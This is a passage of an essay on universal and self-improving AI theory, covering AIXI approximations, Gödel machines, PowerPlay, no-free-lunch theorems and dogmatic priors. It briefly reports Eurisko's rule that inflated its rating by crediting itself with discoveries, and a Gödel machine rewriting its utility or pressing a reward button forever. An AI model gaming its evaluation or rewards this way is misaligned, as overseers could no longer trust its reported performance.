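Some of these games are subtle despite their small size. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors. Opening the one that hides gold earns 10 points, and opening the one that hides a tiger loses 100. Listening takes away one point and gives the right location 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after two reports that agree gains about 6.7. The agent has to learn from its rewards alone that it should listen before opening a door, and how many times.

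Success in other games is less impressive than it sounds. The opponent at noughts and crosses moved at random, so the agent only had to learn to make legal moves and beat a player with no strategy. The rock-paper-scissors opponent had a deliberate weakness, which was that it always repeated rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, had a stronger opponent that followed an optimal strategy. Even a perfect player in the agent's seat wins only 1/18 of a chip per round on average against that opponent.

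The Pacman experiment tested whether the method scales. The agent had to move through a 17 by 17 maze with four ghosts. It earned 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 50 when a ghost caught it, 10 for hitting a wall and 1 for each move. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, so the experiment can show that the agent improved but not how close it came to that score.

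Veness and colleagues measured performance by switching off the random actions and averaging the reward over 5,000 cycles. They report that MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all their test domains. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. U-Tree did well on most games but became slow to run, completing 50,000 cycles in two days of training. MC-AIXI-CTW takes the same time per cycle however long its history, so it can run for millions of cycles. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight processor cores.

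### Did it silence the critics?

Hutter wrote in 2012 that these applications of universal artificial intelligence (UAI), the theory around AIXI, were "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory". He stressed that a single agent had learned Pacman, poker and noughts and crosses without domain knowledge or even the rules.

The agent did learn without being given the rules, which is a real achievement. But people set its memory, planning distance and amount of random exploration separately for each game, and they decided what it could see. In Pacman it received 16 yes-or-no facts, including where there were walls, whether a ghost was in sight in each direction, and whether food was within two, three or four squares. An agent that started from the screen's pixels would have had to work out that such things matter.

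The bigger problem is that the agent lacks the part of AIXI that made it universal. Context trees can represent any pattern in which the next observation depends in a fixed way on a limited stretch of recent history, but many short programs produce other patterns. In the OOPS experiment, a five-instruction program wrote any number of ones followed by the same number of twos. No context tree can predict where the twos stop if the run of twos is longer than its memory, because its memory then contains only twos. In Pacman, the agent has no memory of a ghost that went out of sight five moves ago.

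Veness and colleagues therefore prove good prediction only for environments with this kind of limited memory, given a large enough tree. To show that long-run rewards come close to the best possible, they also assume that no mistake is permanent. They admit that their argument for the complete agent "isn't completely rigorous".

MC-AIXI-CTW therefore shows that the theory can inspire a working program, but not that anyone can run a universal agent. Hutter hoped that a variant would learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s, but when a single method learned dozens of them a few years later, it was a neural network. In a later report, much more cautious than his 2012 article, Hutter, Genewein and colleagues write that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive and that the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. They compare AIXI with thermodynamics, from which an engineer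 can't immediately work out how to build a modern engine.

### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI's definition treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines that exchange messages. A real agent is part of its world, and so are any other agents like it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXI agents met, neither agent's hypotheses would include the other, so the theorem about prediction would no longer apply.

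*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, proposes a remedy. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe.

This changes what the agent does when it meets a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of the other player's. The embedded agent treats its decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will do the same, so it cooperates. The simplicity prior supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

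The agent's predictions converge only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. This removes an inconsistency from the theory, but an agent that needs such an oracle is no easier to run than AIXI.

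A more practical objection is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, using worlds like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours. Some patterns in this grid work as computers, so in principle an agent could run inside it. But the agent would occupy a finite patch of cells, and however large the patch, the rest of the grid could contain more than the agent could represent.

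Such an agent can't count on finding the true description of its world and then relying on it, as AIXI would. It has to keep adapting and choose how to use its limited memory. The paper proves a version of this for agents whose goal is "interactivity", meaning behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from the agent's own past. An agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. The result depends partly on the choice of goal, since an agent that only has to play noughts and crosses loses nothing by stopping once it plays perfectly. When Lewandowski and colleagues trained neural networks to pursue interactivity, larger deep linear networks sustained it better than smaller ones, while deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain it.

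The objection weakens the case for expecting approximations of AIXI to share its strengths. Veness and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the agent's hypotheses include a good model of the environment, and in a big enough world, a small agent may not have one. The objection doesn't refute any theorem about AIXI itself, because AIXI has no size limit.

### Leaving most of the work to a predictor

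*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that directly predicts the return from an action, which AIXI has to calculate from whole sequences of possible observations. A return is the total reward over the next *H* cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds it down to one of *M* levels. With ten levels, a return of 0.37 becomes 0.3, and adding levels can make the rounding error as small as desired. Predicting returns directly simplifies planning, but a predictor that considers every program is still incomputable.

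Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, and large neural networks. Training a network to predict sequences also trains it to compress them, and a large enough network with enough data could approach Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Adding planning would then give something resembling AIXI. They consider these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

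This may be the most promising way to approximate AIXI, but the agent would no longer start from nothing. The proposed networks learn from internet-scale data, much of it written by people, so they already contain a great deal of what AIXI would have to discover. An agent built on one would be a seeded learner, a system that starts from a model already trained on human data.

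## Could a general learner invent its own learning methods and memory?

OOPS once improved its own search, when three instructions made the code of an earlier solution more probable. The hope behind blank-slate learners is that such improvements would continue and grow, until the learner had better methods than any its designer could have supplied. The argument has four steps:

1. Every learning method and every scheme for organising memory is a program.
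2. A general learner searches through all programs, so its search includes better learning methods and better memory schemes.
3. Given enough time, it can find some of them and recognise that they are better.
4. Each improvement helps it find the next one.

We have little reason to doubt that learning methods are programs, because a computer runs a program whenever it learns, stores or retrieves something. No program computes Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's actions exactly, but a learner only needs a better method than the one it has.

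A search through all programs includes learning methods, though the learner may not be able to use every one it finds. OOPS, for example, can't replace its own rules for dividing up time.

Recognising a better learning method is harder. Levin search depends on a quick test, such as checking whether a program has sorted a list, but a learning method shows its value only on tasks that the learner hasn't met yet. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that if judging one behaviour takes a learner's whole life, the learner can test only one behaviour.

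Most of the dispute is about whether each improvement helps to find the next. Suppose the first improvement is 30 bits long and each test takes a thousand steps. At a billion steps a second, the search takes about 18 minutes. Suppose each improvement then shortens all later searches by 10 bits, but each new improvement is 12 bits longer than the last, measured in the original language. The difficulty rises by two bits each time, so each search takes four times as long as the one before, and the eleventh takes 36 years. If every improvement saved 12 bits, each search would take 18 minutes. If it saved 14, the searches would keep getting shorter. Nobody knows which of these cases describes real learning methods. The OOPS experiment produced only one such saving, of 11 bits.

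An improvement also has to save more time than it takes to find. If a method takes a year to find and halves the length of all later searches, it saves time overall only if more than two years of searching would otherwise remain. Reserving a fixed share of time for seeking improvements limits the time lost if there are none, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

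The success-story algorithm, which protected adaptive Levin search from harmful changes in the 1997 maze, can also protect a learner that changes how it learns. This learner's instructions can change the probabilities of its future instructions, including the ones that make such changes. Schmidhuber calls this a self-modifying policy. The learner makes all the changes itself, and the success-story algorithm, which stays fixed, can only undo them.

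*A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the test that the algorithm applied in the maze as a formula. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time *t*, and let *c*₁ to *c_n* be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. All of them survive if

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(c_1)}{t-c_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(c_n)}{t-c_n}$$

Suppose a learner made one change at step 400, when it had 20 points, and another at step 800, when it had 60. At step 1,000 it has 100 points. It has averaged 0.10 points per step since the start, 0.13 since the first change and 0.20 since the second, so the algorithm keeps both changes. By step 1,600 it has 135 points, and the averages have fallen to 0.084, 0.096 and 0.094. The average since the second change is now slightly lower than the average since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change.

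Each average runs up to the present, so it includes the effects of whatever the change led to later. If the change at step 400 altered how the learner modifies itself, its average includes the effects of every modification made in the new way. The algorithm therefore tests learning methods as well as behaviour.

The success-story algorithm can't tell why rewards came faster, though. If the tasks become easier after step 800, a useless change survives, and if they become harder, the algorithm may undo a useful one. A Gödel machine requires proof, so the 2020 survey's description of this combination as a computationally stable Gödel machine is too generous. Schmidhuber considers the success-story algorithm much less powerful in theory than a Gödel machine, because it relies on measurements and doesn't necessarily encourage the best changes.

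He reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task purely by modifying themselves, in a partially observable environment with far more possible states than most environments in the literature. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the early work promising and mentions later successes with multiple agents, but adds that nobody had yet scaled self-modifying policies to modern neural networks.

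### The Gödel machine: proof before change

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial program has two parts: an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the whole program. The searcher starts with axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
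- what actions cost and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designer assumes about the environment, which may be no more than that its behaviour follows some computable probability distribution
- arithmetic, logic and probability
- the initial program itself
- the utility function, usually the total reward that the machine can expect before its life ends

A program can contain a complete description of itself without any circularity, just as some programs print their own text.

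The searcher tests "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them much as Levin search does. They can add only axioms, conclusions that follow by valid rules, and observed facts about the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get into a proof. A proof technique can also put forward a piece of code called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine. The machine runs this code only after proving a "target theorem" of the form

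$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here *u* is the utility, *s* the machine's complete state and *Env* the state of the environment. The machine runs *switchprog* at time *t*₁ if *switchbit* is set to 1, and otherwise carries on as before. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. If too little time remains, the machine doesn't switch.

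Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite made this way has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the unchanged program would keep looking for rewrites, so its utility already takes into account everything it would find later.

For example, suppose a machine will run for 1,000 hours and earns 1 franc an hour. One rewrite would double its income, for a total of 2,000 francs, but delete the proof searcher. Suppose the axioms also imply that the searcher will find a rewrite worth 5 francs an hour after another 100 hours. Waiting is worth 100 + 4,500 = 4,600 francs, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better and keeps searching. A version of the first rewrite that kept the searcher would earn 200 + 4,500 = 4,700 francs, and the machine could adopt it at once.

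The same test applies to every part of the program. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. It may also delete its proof searcher, for example if the greatest reward comes from pressing the same button as fast as possible forever.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, so a Gödel machine that never changes itself also satisfies it. The comparison also covers only what the present searcher would find, so a far better rewrite may exist that the searcher would never reach.

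### Unprovable and unaffordable rewrites

Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though their usefulness can't be proved, and a Gödel machine has to ignore them. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a better method without proof because it did well in trials, and the success-story algorithm does the same.

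Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, raises a more specific problem. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a Gödel machine evaluates a new proof searcher that uses the same axioms. The machine can't justify trusting the new searcher's later rewrites on the grounds that the searcher would prove each one useful first, because the machine would then have to prove that its own axioms lead only to truths. It needs some more particular argument. Rewrites that only make the searcher faster may avoid part of the difficulty.

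Yampolskiy also mentions the "procrastination paradox". If making a change later is just as good as making it now, the machine can't prove that now is better, so it may put the change off forever. Schmidhuber has a version of the target theorem that requires only that a change not make things worse, which would break such ties.

The time needed to find proofs is probably the bigger obstacle. With 64 equally likely instructions, a proof technique of ten instructions has a probability of 2^-60. At a billion steps a second, the initial searcher may take 36 years to run the first step of that technique. For a technique of twenty instructions, it may take more than 40 billion billion years. The machine could shorten these times by improving its searcher, but it first has to find a proof using the initial one.

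Some proofs should be much easier than others. The machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one routine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worthwhile if the rewrite takes very little of the machine's lifetime. In another example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It can't work out the best route in time, but it might be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying.

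Such a proof still needs axioms about fridges and shops, or observations from which the machine can derive the facts it needs. A blank-slate learner starts with neither, so the first rewrites it could prove useful would probably concern its own software, which the axioms describe completely. It would be much harder to prove the value of a learning method that relies on some regularity in the world, such as objects keeping their shape when they move.

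The 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper ends with an open practical question about which theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. In 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a virtual machine that could run a first implementation of the Gödel machine in self-reflective code. No Gödel machine since then seems to have proved and carried out a rewrite of practical importance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, tests its changes instead of proving them useful.

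### PowerPlay: a learner that sets its own tasks

OOPS needs a teacher to put its tasks in a helpful order. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, which he proposed in 2011, looks for the tasks as well. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

1. The unchanged solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
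3. The changed solver can still do all the earlier tasks.

It then adds the task to its list and starts again. The search begins with the pairs that are quickest to describe and check, so each new task is only just beyond what the solver can already do, as a teacher would try to arrange.

PowerPlay's rule partly prevents the learner from filling its list with trivial tasks, such as adding 1 to 17 and then adding 1 to 18. Once the solver has a general routine for addition, it can already do all such sums, so they no longer count as new. But the rule doesn't direct the learner towards tasks that people care about, and there are infinitely many others. PowerPlay lacks the hints that a teacher's sequence of tasks would provide.

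Checking every old task after every change could also take a lot of computing time. If the solver consists of separate parts, only the tasks that use the altered part need rechecking. Schmidhuber and two colleagues tried PowerPlay with a small recurrent neural network. They reported that the network often reused parts of earlier skills and that the search tended to select changes affecting few old tasks. The experiment showed that the method can run and that some organisation can develop without a designer, but the tasks were very simple.

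### What it would take to discover a memory

The learner would have to find a memory scheme through the same search it uses for everything else. This is hard partly because the scheme needs two matching programs, one to store information and one to retrieve it, and neither is much use alone. If each program is 20 bits long, the learner has to find 40 bits at once, which takes about a million times as long as finding 20.

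The benefit also comes late. Suppose a learner has 1,024 stored programs, so naming one takes ten bits. An index that narrowed the choice to eight suitable programs would reduce this to three bits, so a new program that calls three stored ones would save 21 bits. If consulting the index took five bits, the net saving would be 16 bits, and the search would be about 65,000 times shorter. But an index solves no task by itself, so OOPS would keep one only as part of a program that solved a task.

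The other mechanisms could in principle do better here. The success-story algorithm credits a change for later rewards, so an index could survive if it began to help before the algorithm undid it. A Gödel machine could adopt an index before it had any benefit, if it proved that the index would save time over the rest of its lifetime. PowerPlay may count doing an old task faster, or with less storage, as a new task, which directly favours reorganising its stored knowledge.

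Schmidhuber expects OOPS to develop such organisation itself, with much of the knowledge in later programs concerning how to use earlier ones. The opening of the Hanoi solver is a small example. In a survey he wrote in 2003, he says only that this "may" happen. The expectation seems right in the sense that a successful learner with many stored programs would have to know how to find the useful ones, but it doesn't follow that a search would discover that knowledge with an acceptable amount of computation.

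A designer can avoid some of this computation by supplying part of the scheme. Schmidhuber suggests an instruction that counts how often combinations of instructions occur in stored programs and temporarily makes the common ones more probable. He also mentions a slower, more sophisticated statistical analysis. Either would probably help a good deal, but a person would then have decided how the learner uses its past experience.

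### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall asks whether the "bootstrap fallacy" is a fallacy. Just as some computers are universal, there might be a threshold above which a learner can improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical ability universality.

Hall distinguishes it from two other things. The first is the ability to build an equal. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to go further. The second is speed. By extrapolating Moore's law, Hall estimated that software with human-level ability would run a thousand times faster after ten years and could read a book in one second, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a person couldn't.

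Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko are the examples people cite most often as evidence for the fallacy. AM, from the mid-1970s, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then produced less and less of interest. Eurisko could also modify its own rules of thumb, but it eventually stalled too. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a national tournament for a space-battle game, though he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

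Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM had worked at first because its concepts were short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to one meaningful definition often produced another. As the definitions grew longer, fewer of the changes made sense. Rules of thumb were longer still, so Lenat, rather than the program, had to design a new language for Eurisko in which small changes to them would be meaningful.

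Eurisko also shows how hard it is for a learner to judge its own changes. Lenat found that one highly rated rule only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. A method that judges changes by rewards from outside the learner, such as the success-story algorithm, would make this particular trick useless.

Hall compares AM's difficulty with evolution's. Each structure a search builds enlarges the space of further possibilities, so the search should halt, as AM did, unless something keeps it manageable. Evolution did not halt at single-celled life, and Hall takes this as a sign that a technique for keeping the search manageable exists.

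Hall uses animals as another argument against universality. Many species learn, but each reaches a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Individual people don't improve themselves exponentially either. They learn fast as children, in fairly fixed phases, and then level off.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing evidence on the other side. A scientist has limited memory, learns slowly and eventually dies, but Hall sees no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. Scientists have also replaced ways of thinking that seemed natural, such as the belief in an absolute up and down. Each person has a bias and may never escape it, but a community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, so Hall concludes that universality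 is possible.

This is good evidence that a group of learners can improve its methods for centuries. It's weaker evidence for a learner that starts from nothing, because every scientist starts with a human brain and an education. Science has also grown by adding people and instruments, so we can't tell how much of its progress came from better methods of learning. Hall suspects that the average person may be just below the threshold, and that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. If so, AM and Eurisko may have stalled because they were far below the threshold, and a blank-slate learner would have to reach it before it could keep improving on its own.

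Part of Hall's argument for a slow takeoff has not held up well. He thought the first human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. But by 2025, agents were revising their own prompts, code and tools, as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes.

### How far could self-improvement go?

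Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Ordinary self-improvement usually has diminishing returns. He illustrates this with a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. The first pass might make it, say, 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

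He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney. If a program writes its successor without outside help, and each successor does the same, the information in the *n*-th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, because anyone could reproduce that program from the first one and the number *n*. A billion rewrites would therefore add only about 30 bits, plus some overhead. Information in this sense is different from ability. A table of perfect chess moves contains very little information, because a short program could compute the whole table if given an impractically long time. A learner could therefore become far faster without breaking the bound. It can also gain information by observing the world, which the proof excludes.

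Yampolskiy also argues, less successfully, that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a new problem, it could solve that problem all along and so never really improved. This shows only that self-modification can't extend what a program would eventually do. It ignores how long that takes, and a reduction from a billion years to an hour is the kind of improvement that a learner with limited resources needs.

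His practical objections are harder to dismiss. A change may make a program better at chess and worse at poker, and someone has to decide whether that is an improvement. Small errors that do no harm at first can build up over many versions until they damage the part of the program that judges new versions. A Gödel machine's proofs protect against this only as far as its axioms describe the hardware correctly. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes mistakes, so a realistic machine could prove only that a change is probably useful.

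Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns a different danger, that a learner may improve its score while losing the ability to learn. A program might, for example, use a polynomial curve to classify numbers as positive or negative examples. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points, so one of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even random ones. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it ends up with a perfect score on its 20 examples, but that score gives no reason to expect it to classify the next number correctly.

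Their definition of learnability requires that enough examples bring a learner close to the best available hypothesis, with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this property if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of the whole set of hypotheses it could ever reach. Adding new features or a retrieval memory can endanger the property because it enlarges the set, while changing how the learner searches a fixed set does not. They recommend accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

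The theorem concerns the number of examples, not computing time, and assumes independent examples from an unchanging source. It doesn't rule out learners that consider all programs, even though their flexibility is unlimited. Solomonoff's predictor is one such learner, and it avoids fitting noise only because its prior favours short programs. Its error bound depends on the source of the data, so the bound isn't the kind of guarantee the theorem covers.

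## Can a learner do without built-in assumptions?

Solomonoff's preference for short programs is an assumption about the world. Some preference, or bias, is unavoidable, because any finite set of examples fits many hypotheses that disagree about the next example. Hall lists an objection to universal learners based on this fact. According to the objection, a stronger bias makes learning faster, but it narrows what the learner can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. A learner with a weak bias can handle only very small problems. If both points are right, every usable learner has limited generality.

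Hall cites Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) for this view. Metapsychology's review of the book, also titled *What Is Thought?*, quotes Baum as writing that much learning in animals, and presumably in people, "is not general-purpose but specifically biased in". His main example, quoted in Palermo's *Book Review* (2020), is that a person of 40 can learn to ride a bicycle or go to medical school, but can't pick up a new language as effortlessly as a child does. Baum concludes that children have a special-purpose ability for language. He thinks they mostly learn labels and grammar, because their genes already encode a detailed bias towards the concepts behind the words.

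Baum (2008) argues in *Project to Build Programs that Understand* that assembling a program from primitive instructions without a detailed plan usually takes far too much computing time, but that the search becomes manageable if one can split the program into about six parts and build each from a handful of meaningful modules. Suppose a program has 30 instructions, each chosen from 64 possibilities. Searching for all 30 at once means up to 2^180 candidates, while searching separately for six parts of five instructions each means about 6.4 billion in total, provided that each part has its own test. Baum wanted people to supply the plan and guide the construction. He still aimed for a program that could quickly write new programs for new problems, so he objected more to starting from nothing than to broad learning.

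The objection doesn't prove that general learners are impossible, because a bias can rank hypotheses without excluding any. A learner could spend half its time on a specialised method for languages and half on Levin search through all programs. It would learn languages at half the specialist's speed and everything else at half the speed of Levin search. No learner can be fast at everything, though. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand candidates can each have a probability of one in a thousand or higher. The usefulness of a general learner therefore depends on whether the tasks people care about have enough in common for one bias to suit most of them.

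### No free lunch

Suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the rule "repeat the last bit" is right for half of them (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the rule "switch to the other bit" is right for the other half. No rule can do better, because 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow any two bits.

David Wolpert proved a general "no-free-lunch" theorem in 1996. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, every learner correctly classifies 50% of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all problems of sorting examples into two classes. Another version is that for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly while some other learner does perfectly. Researchers often cite these theorems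 as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem.

The 50% figure depends on giving every problem the same probability. In the three-bit example, suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 3/8 and the other six sequences 1/24 each. "Repeat the last bit" is then right five times out of six, and "switch" is right one time out of six.

Schmidhuber defends OOPS by replying that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over a finite set of problems, although there are infinitely many other distributions. He also argues that people don't pick tasks at random, and that almost all of computer science deals with a few atypical sets of problems that have regularities to exploit.

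He also points out that a uniform distribution over infinitely many things does not exist. If every program had a probability of one in a trillion, the first trillion programs would use up all the probability. Anyone who designs a search through all programs therefore has to favour some of them. Since the number of possible programs grows with length, longer ones must on average receive less probability. This gives the simplicity prior some support that doesn't depend on facts about the world, though it leaves open which programs count as short.

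Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to a different premise of the theorems, that a learning algorithm works from data alone. On that premise, any bias must be part of the algorithm and needs its own justification. They argue that many standard algorithms also depend on a model, which the user chooses for each application. Schmidhuber's guarantee for OOPS fits this description because it holds relative to whatever initial probabilities the designer supplies.

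Wolpert himself accepts that there are some free lunches. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz recommends "meta-induction", which bases its predictions on the methods that have predicted best so far. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2023) classes the advantage of meta-induction as a free lunch that comes from correlations between the errors of different methods. He doesn't accept meta-induction as a solution to the problem of induction.

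### How many domains can one bias serve?

Schmidhuber answers a mathematical worry with the factual claim that real problems share structure. Goldblum and colleagues tested this claim. At most one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more, so data from a uniform distribution are almost always incompressible. A model that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, so no model of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough set of random labels. But on most of the real tabular datasets they tried, which came from many fields, a trained neural network compressed the labels to well below their original size.

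They then gave such tables to networks designed for photographs. Each column became one pixel of an image, although neighbouring columns are no more related than distant ones. The tasks included predicting clicks on advertisements and flight delays. The networks still performed well on new examples, and a formula based only on how compressible the trained network is accounted for most of that performance.

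Language models show a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetical expressions, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it, and the bias was stronger in the largest version than in much smaller ones. This bias could have come from GPT-3's training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings. These too produced repetitive sequences of bits far more often than irregular ones.

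This is good evidence that one broad bias can serve many domains, but it has limits. It concerns repetition, which is only the most obvious kind of simplicity. People also chose to collect these datasets, probably because they expected to find patterns in them. And researchers arrived at these network designs after decades of trials on real data, so even an untrained network reflects human experience.

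A flexible learner with a mild preference for simpler solutions can also work with both small and large amounts of data. Goldblum and colleagues fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that was larger for higher powers. These did at least as well as low-degree polynomials when data were scarce, and at least as well as unpenalised high-degree ones when data were plentiful. This counts against the claim that a learner must give up generality to learn from few examples.

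Computing time is a harder problem than data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone uses 20,000 test examples to choose the best of 100 million models, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. By the same reasoning, choosing from 10 quadrillion models takes only about 36,000 examples, but the learner has to try 100 million times as many models. Each extra bit of program length adds a fixed number of examples and doubles the number of programs to search. A blank-slate learner therefore needs a strong bias mainly to save time.

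Goldblum and colleagues also note that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, does a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents it from running many short algorithms that would generalise well, and they cite work in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems. The Hanoi solver that OOPS found is a recursive program of ten instructions. What counts as simple may therefore differ between a transformer and a programming language, and it also differs between programming languages.

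### Short in which language?

Suppose that a program has *l* bits in language V, and that one can write an interpreter for V in language U using *c* bits. The interpreter followed by the program is then a program in U, so the shortest program in U for any data *x* satisfies

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. The constant *c* is the same for all data. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem, and it is the usual reason for not worrying about the choice of language.

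The theorem is reassuring for prediction, because a difference in program length hardly matters after enough data. The bound on Solomonoff's total expected error is the length of the true program times ln 2, so adding 30 bits to that length raises the bound by about 21, spread over an endless sequence.

The choice of language can greatly affect how long a search takes. Suppose a solution is 20 bits long in a well-chosen language and runs for 1,000 steps. At a billion steps a second, Levin search needs about one second to find it, ignoring small constant factors. In a language where the same solution takes 50 bits, the search takes 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) times as long, or almost 36 years. Thirty bits is less than four characters of text, and an interpreter for a practical programming language would normally be far longer.

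OOPS could in principle incur this penalty only once. If it found the 30-bit interpreter and froze it, later programs could call it and be almost as short as in the better language. But somebody would have to set a task that the interpreter solved, and OOPS would still have to find the interpreter in its first search. The designer can avoid that search by choosing suitable instructions, as Schmidhuber did for the Towers of Hanoi, but this puts knowledge of the tasks into the language.

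Nobody has found a neutral language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010. He imagined moving at random between universal computers, with a move more likely when the interpreter was short, and looked for the computers where this process would spend most of its time. But the process has no stable distribution. One could instead require short interpreters to and from some standard computer, but someone would still have to choose that computer.

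### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

For AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, a bad choice of language can do lasting damage. Leike and Hutter show this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy, such as "always press button A", and describe an environment ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. If the agent ever departs from the policy, ν gives it no reward from then on. The new prior combines the two:

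$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment keeps some weight, so ξ′ still counts as universal.

Let ε be 0.01. The weights then have a ratio of 100 to 1, so the agent assigns 99% probability to its rewards ending if it leaves the policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that button A gives 0.2 per press, and that button B would really give 1. The agent expects 0.2 from pressing A and less than 0.01 on average from pressing B, even if B gives the highest possible reward when the threat is false, so it presses A. This gives it no evidence about the threat, because ν and ξ predict the same results for an agent that keeps to the policy. The 99% therefore never changes, and the agent would try B only if it came to expect less than 0.01 from A.

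The computer behind this prior needn't be very different from an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, it needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. Those bits hardly affect the bound on prediction errors, but they are enough to stop the agent from ever finding the better button, so AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance at predicting bits. If the policy gets every third bit right, it earns an average reward of 1/3, and AIXI follows it even though random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected, because the threat is to later rewards.

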